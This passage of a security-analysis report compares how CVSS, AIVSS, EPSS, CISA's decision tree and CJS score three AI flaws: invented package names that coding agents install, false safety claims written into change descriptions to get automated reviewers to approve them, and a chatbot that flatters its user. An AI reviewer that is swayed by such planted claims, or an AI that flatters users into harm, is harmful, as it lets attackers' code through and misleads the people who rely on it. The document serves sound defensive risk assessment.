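The false safety claim raises the same questions. If the reviewer merges whatever it approves, an analyst can treat it and the project's code as one system whose integrity the attacker destroys:

`AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N/VC:N/VI:H/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`

This scores 8.7, or High. The attacker needs an account to propose the change, but FIRST generally doesn't count an account that anyone can open as a privilege. If the reviewer only advises, the project's code becomes a subsequent system and a human maintainer has to accept the change. The claim may also work on only some reviewers. The vector is then

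`AV:N/AC:L/AT:P/PR:N/UI:A/VC:N/VI:L/VA:N/SC:N/SI:H/SA:N`

and the score is 4.6, or Medium. The next table makes the changes one at a time, each added to those above it.

| Change to the vector | Invented package | False safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| None (broad reading) | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| Treat the model or reviewer as the vulnerable system, and the computer or code as a subsequent one | 7.9 | 7.7 |
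| Set Attack Requirements to Present | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Count the person who takes part (narrow reading) | 5.8 | 4.6 |

An analyst could rate Attack Complexity High if the attacker has to get round a malware scanner or an instruction to the reviewer to distrust descriptions, but the narrow scores would stay at 5.8 and 4.6. The algorithm groups Attack Complexity with Attack Requirements, and the score is the same whether one or both take the harder value.

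Attack Vector is also open to dispute. The user guide recommends Local, not Network, when a person has to download the malicious content. Choosing Local would lower the narrow score for the invented package from 5.8 to 5.2.

Adding evidence about attackers widens the gap between the broad and narrow readings. All the scores so far leave Exploit Maturity blank, which CVSS scores as if attacks were under way. If the analyst enters Proof-of-Concept because researchers have demonstrated both attacks, the invented package scores 8.9 on the broad reading and 2.6 on the narrow one, and the false claim scores 7.7 and 2.1. The gap for the package grows from 3.5 points to 6.3, with one score just below Critical and the other rated Low.

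These vectors are deliberately far apart, so the gaps between their scores show the range of defensible answers, not how much real analysts disagree. The order of the two flaws varies less than their scores. An analyst who applies the broad reading to both flaws, or the narrow reading to both, ranks the package flaw first, but either flaw can come first if different people score them. A list by one consistent team might therefore be usable even when a list merged from several teams is not.

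### The chatbot's zero

The flattering chatbot scores 0 because the CVSS impact metrics cover only the effects of a successful exploit, and there is no exploit here. CVSS has a Safety value for predictable injury to people. It covers "major injuries to one or more persons" or worse, but only if the injuries result from exploiting a technical vulnerability.

An analyst who ignored that condition, treated the flattery as an exploit with a Low loss of integrity and Passive user interaction, and selected Safety would get a score of 7.9, or High. The zero therefore depends entirely on what counts as an exploit, and doesn't mean that the user suffered no harm.

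FIRST lets other groups extend CVSS with new metrics, and mentions privacy and safety as possible subjects. An extension could describe the chatbot's harm, but any score it produced would have to adjust an existing CVSS score, which here is zero.

### The effect of deployment on AIVSS

AIVSS adds points to a CVSS score based on the agent's abilities. The analyst sums these abilities as F, on a scale from 0 to 10. The next table compares a restricted agent (F = 2) with a powerful one (F = 7). All other inputs are the same for both agents, including OWASP's default threat multiplier of 0.97 and no reduction for protections.

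| Flaw | CVSS score | AIVSS, F = 2 | AIVSS, F = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented package, broad reading | 9.3 | 9.4 | 9.8 |
| Invented package, narrow reading | 5.8 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| False safety claim, broad reading | 8.7 | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| False safety claim, narrow reading | 4.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Flattering chatbot | 0 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

A coding agent would almost certainly have an F of at least 2, because it gets about one point for taking instructions in ordinary language and another for writing and running code. An agent with an F of 7 might also act without approval, use powerful tools and remember what it learned in earlier sessions.

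Moving from the restricted agent to the powerful one adds 2.1 points to the package's narrow score but only 0.4 to its broad one. The effect of deployment therefore depends on whether the analyst chose the narrow or broad reading in CVSS. The gap between the two scores also shrinks, from 2.8 points at F = 2 to 1.1 at F = 7, but only because the formula pushes both towards 10. The analysts still disagree about the flaw as much as before.

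The last row misuses the method. OWASP defines an agentic system as one that pursues goals and acts through external tools, which excludes a chatbot that only talks. An analyst who entered the zero into the formula anyway would get 6.8 for flattery by a powerful agent, higher than the 6.6 for an invented package in a restricted agent.

### A substitute for EPSS

None of the three flaws has a CVE identifier, so none can have an EPSS score or an entry in KEV. The maker of a coding agent could request a CVE for its product installing packages without checking them. The CVE would cover that product, but not the invented package names or other companies' agents that do the same.

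An analyst can still work through CISA's decision tree by hand. Attackers can automate the package attack and gain total control of the computer. The deadline is three days if strangers can reach the computer over a public network, and 60 days if they cannot. A reviewer that reads changes from anybody is publicly exposed. If it merges changes itself, the attack is automatable and gives partial control of the project, so the deadline is 14 days. If a maintainer has to accept the change, the attack is no longer fully automatable and the deadline is 60 days. Either flaw can therefore be more urgent, depending on how the agent and reviewer are set up.

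For invented packages, Churilov's registration study provides a rough substitute for the EPSS probability. People registered 25 of 2,282 invented names in about 191 days:

25 / 2,282 = 1.10% in 191 days

1.10% × 30 / 191 = 0.17% per name per 30 days

Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 0.12% to 0.25%. The calculation assumes that registrations arrive at a steady rate. This seems reasonable because, for the names that Churilov never published, the median registration came 89 days into the study period, near its midpoint.

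A vulnerability with an EPSS score of 0.17% would usually be a low priority to fix. But EPSS forecasts exploitation, and registering a name is at most a step towards that and is often innocent. Only one of the 25 registrations definitely carried malware, while 22 could have been harmless or malicious. The rate per name per 30 days therefore ranges from 0.007%, counting only the confirmed case, to 0.16%, counting the 22 ambiguous ones as well. This uncertainty is much greater than the sampling error.

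Exploitation also requires a model to give the name to someone who then installs the package, which the study did not measure. The figure does not show how much of the risk comes from hallucination either.

Nothing comparable exists for false safety claims. An attacker can word a false claim in countless ways and change it for each target. No public register records these claims, so there is no total to divide by. Experiments report high success rates, but those rates measure how often attempts succeed, not how often attackers make them.

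Researchers could start with open-source projects, whose proposed changes and automated reviews are often public. They could sample changes that a reviewer approved, check the claims in the descriptions, and count how many of the changes were harmful. Deciding whether a false claim was a lie or an honest mistake would be harder.

### What each flaw adds for an attacker

CJS applies only to jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so using it here is an analogy. Anthropic's cyber safeguards also don't cover social engineering without malware, which would exclude many uses of a false claim. But for both attacks, it is still useful to ask what an attacker can do that existing methods did not already allow, which is the question behind the first CJS axis, capability gain.

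The obvious comparison for an invented package is typosquatting. Among the names that all five of Churilov's models invented, 58% of mentions are of names one character away from a real package's name. A typosquatter might have thought of many of these without a model.

Hallucination helps the attacker most when the invented name doesn't closely resemble a particular package. A defender looking for misspellings could miss the name, and the victim gets it from an assistant they trust. The attacker can also learn in advance which names the models tend to repeat. The gain is therefore small but above zero, and it will shrink if registries start to block those names.

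The right baseline for a false safety claim is ordinary lying. Where an automated reviewer has replaced human judgment, an attacker gains a real advantage by rehearsing the claim in private, probably a larger one than a typosquatter gains from hallucination. If a person still checks every change properly, the advantage may be close to zero.

The package attack scores higher on the other axes taken together. Researchers have published both techniques, so discoverability is high for each. Registering a package is free, which makes weaponization easy. Rewriting a description until it persuades a particular reviewer takes more work, though an AI agent can do most of it. Breadth is harder to judge, because one package name or description affects few targets but the method that produced it works against many.

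If an analyst decides that typosquatters already had everything they needed, the package scores CJS-0. The chatbot stays at CJS-0 because there is no attacker.

### How the rankings compare

| Method | Invented package | False safety claim | Flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in ordinary use | Low | Moderate | High |
| CVSS v4.0 Base score | 5.8 to 9.3 | 4.6 to 8.7 | 0 |
| AIVSS, F = 2 | 6.6 to 9.4 | 5.6 to 9.0 | Out of scope |
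| AIVSS, F = 7 | 8.7 to 9.8 | 8.3 to 9.6 | Out of scope |
| KEV and EPSS | No entry or score | No entry or score | No entry or score |
| Substitute for EPSS | 0.17% per name per 30 days (registration only) | None | None |
| CISA's decision tree | 3 or 60 days | 14 or 60 days | Does not apply |
| CJS by analogy | Small gain, easy to use | Possibly larger gain, harder to use | CJS-0 |

The chatbot's flaw ranks last or is left out under every security method, but it ranks first if the developer orders flaws by harm in ordinary use. No choice of metrics within CVSS or CJS would correct this, because both assume an attacker. An organization that wants to rank all three flaws together has to compare the different kinds of harm itself.

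The false claim gets a moderate rating for ordinary harm because honest programmers also make mistakes. A reviewer that accepts "this input is already checked" from a careless colleague will let bugs through without any attack. This is a reason to fix the flaw even if no criminal exploits it, but none of the security scores reflects this harm.

The methods also give no consistent order for the two attacks. CVSS ranks the package first if one analyst applies the same reading to both, CISA's tree can rank either first, and CJS might rank the false claim first. Only the package has any figure based on events outside the laboratory, so an evidence-based list would include it and leave out the false claim, which nobody has counted.

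### Fifty-six attacks and three AI raters

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) tested whether existing methods distinguish attacks on language models from one another. It used CVSS, SSVC, DREAD and OWASP Risk Rating to score 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injections, theft of a model's data and poisoning of its training. DREAD averages ratings out of 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. OWASP Risk Rating combines a longer list of factors about likelihood and impact.

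Three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity) rated each factor. Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged the three ratings and reviewed the reasoning behind them. They then measured how much the results varied, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for numbers and entropy for categories.

The scores varied little. DREAD's damage ratings were mostly 7, 8 or 9, and their coefficient of variation was below 10% for five of the seven types of attack. Discoverability was usually 5 or 6. Reproducibility varied more, though not consistently across types, and its coefficient of variation reached 21% for prompt injections. SSVC separated the attacks even less. In four of the seven types, it put 28 of 32 attacks in the most urgent category, Immediate.

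CVSS gave the 16 attacks that extract or infer a model's training data only two scores, 6.8 and 8.6, because their ratings differed only in Attack Complexity. But the eight poisoning attacks ranged from 5.3 (Medium) to 9.3 (Critical). CVSS can therefore separate some AI attacks, particularly when they need different levels of access.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that many of the factors are poorly suited to attacks on language models. They may be right, but the low variation in scores is weak evidence for this. Most published attacks are ones that worked, so they could be similar in severity. Averaging three raters also pulls scores towards the middle, and language models may tend to give safe ratings of 7 or 8 whatever the subject. Distinguishing between these explanations would require attacks whose severity is known to differ.

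Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked the AI raters on only nine ordinary software vulnerabilities that already had official assessments, and they describe the results as closely aligned. That is fair for CVSS, where the full set of values matched in seven of the nine cases, but for SSVC it matched in only one. They attribute the differences mainly to changes since the official assessments, such as attackers losing interest in a vulnerability, but that explains only two of the eight SSVC mismatches. The CVSS matches may also overstate the raters' accuracy, because the vulnerabilities were old and the models could have seen the official scores in training.

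The study lists one attack, which extracts personal information from a model, under two different types. DREAD, CVSS and SSVC each gave it the same result both times, but OWASP Risk Rating gave it 3.7 (High) under one type and 4.0 (Critical) under the other. Two other attacks both have DREAD ratings of 8, 8, 7, 7 and 5, which average 7.0, but the study lists one as 7 (High) and mistakenly lists the other as 6.4 (Medium).

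In one study, most CVSS users changed at least one rating when they scored the same software vulnerabilities again. Even FIRST's user guide describes one example as a loss of confidentiality only but prints a vector that records a loss of availability instead. Agreement is probably harder to reach on AI findings, because raters must also distinguish the model from the product.

A useful test would have several trained people independently score the same reports of AI flaws, with the deployment fully described, and then score them again some months later. Researchers could then separate disagreement about the method from disagreement about the facts.

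### Stability across prompts and versions

In Churilov's data, hallucination rates appear to depend heavily on the questions. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest share of invented packages of the five models on one set of Stack Overflow questions, at 1.52%, but the highest on one set of prompts written by a language model, at 6.28%. Ranking the models on either set alone would mislead a buyer whose programmers ask the other kind of question.

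The names also differ from model to model. For each pair of models, Churilov divided the number of invented names both produced by the number either produced, and the average was 22%. The figure was only 18% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which come from the same company. A list of dangerous names for one model may therefore be of little use for its replacement. The relative danger of the registries has also changed, since Spracklen and colleagues found more invented names in JavaScript in 2024 and Churilov found more in Python for all five newer models.

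Sometimes it is unclear which version of a model was tested. Churilov requested DeepSeek V3.2, but some answers came back labeled V4-Flash. DeepSeek may have replaced the model during the test or shortly afterwards. A score for "DeepSeek V3.2" could therefore describe a model that users no longer receive.

False claims are at least as unstable, since an appeal that persuades one reviewer can make another more careful. Any of these changes would barely affect the CVSS score for either flaw, because the metrics take so little account of how often a flaw appears. An evidence-based estimate would reflect them, as long as someone kept repeating the measurements.

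### Whether any score predicts attacks

The strongest test of an exploitability score is whether attackers later use the flaws it ranks highest. EPSS passes a version of this test for ordinary software, but there are too few recorded cases of either of the two attacks to test their scores this way.

Registrations provide a very weak test of scores for invented names. People registered about 1% of the names that all five models invented and about 1% of the others. A score based on how many models share a name would therefore not have predicted these registrations, even though a name that all five invent seems most valuable to an attacker because it can reach the most people.

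Such a score could still be useful. There were only 25 registrations, most of them perhaps innocent, so the data could easily not show a real difference. The names that all five models invented were also the ones Churilov accidentally published, which may have deterred attackers if they expected defenders to be watching those names.

AIVSS has even less evidence behind it. OWASP ranks its ten main risks by the severity that experts assign to them. The experts may well be right, but their agreement with the resulting scores could not show that the scores predict attacks, because the scores rest on the same kind of judgment.

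### One name, one model or one deployment

Many of these difficulties come from the choice of what to score, which can change the score greatly. An analyst could score a single invented name, the tendency to invent names, a model that has this tendency, or a deployment in which an agent can install what the model suggests.

Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 605 different names in Churilov's study. If each has a 0.17% chance of registration in 30 days, and the registrations are independent, the chance that somebody registers at least one of them is

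1 − (1 − 0.0017)^605 ≈ 65%

Using the same data, an analyst scoring one name would report a negligible probability, while an analyst scoring the model would report that registration is more likely than not. Counting only confirmed malware lowers the model's probability to about 4%. A longer test would find more names and raise both figures for the model, so a model's probability depends partly on how thoroughly it was tested.

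Recording each invented package name separately suits the people who run package registries, because they can block or reserve a name. But the records would be numerous and unreliable. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported 127 names that all five models invented, and the corrected version reports 104, so anyone who had created a record for each name would have had to withdraw many of them.

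The general tendency is useful to developers who train models, because they can try to reduce it across many names at once and track whether each version improves. But it is too vague for a severity score, because the same tendency is harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Scoring each model separately only partly solves this problem.

FIRST's guidance on software libraries suggests a way to score models, because many products include the same model, much as many programs include the same library of shared code. FIRST tells analysts to score a faulty library for the reasonable worst case and state their assumptions, then score it again for each product that uses it. If a product never calls the faulty part of the library, the score for that product is 0.

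Applied to models, this would give the tendency to invent package names one worst-case score, which assumes an agent that installs anything. The maker of each agent would then publish a score for that agent. An agent limited to approved packages, none of which has an invented name, would score 0, and a chatbot that only suggests code would score lower than an agent that runs it. FIRST already allows several Base scores for one vulnerability if each specifies the versions and platforms it covers. For AI products, each score should also specify the model version, the tools and any approval step.

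Deployment is therefore the best unit for scoring severity, because it fixes most of the facts on which the two readings of each flaw differed. An analyst can look up whether the agent has its own access rights, whether a person approves its actions and whether it can reach other systems. Deployment is a poor unit for collecting evidence of attacks, because a single company's agents may never be attacked. Analysts have to pool reports from many deployments under a shared identifier, such as the package name or model version.

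A record for each deployment could link to the model version and any known names, so that companies using the same model learn when one of them is attacked. False safety claims would still have no unit as specific as a name. Researchers could group them by type, such as claims of earlier approval, but two claims of the same type may differ in how well they work. A project would learn from pooled reports that attackers are using such claims, but not whether its own reviewer would accept the next one.
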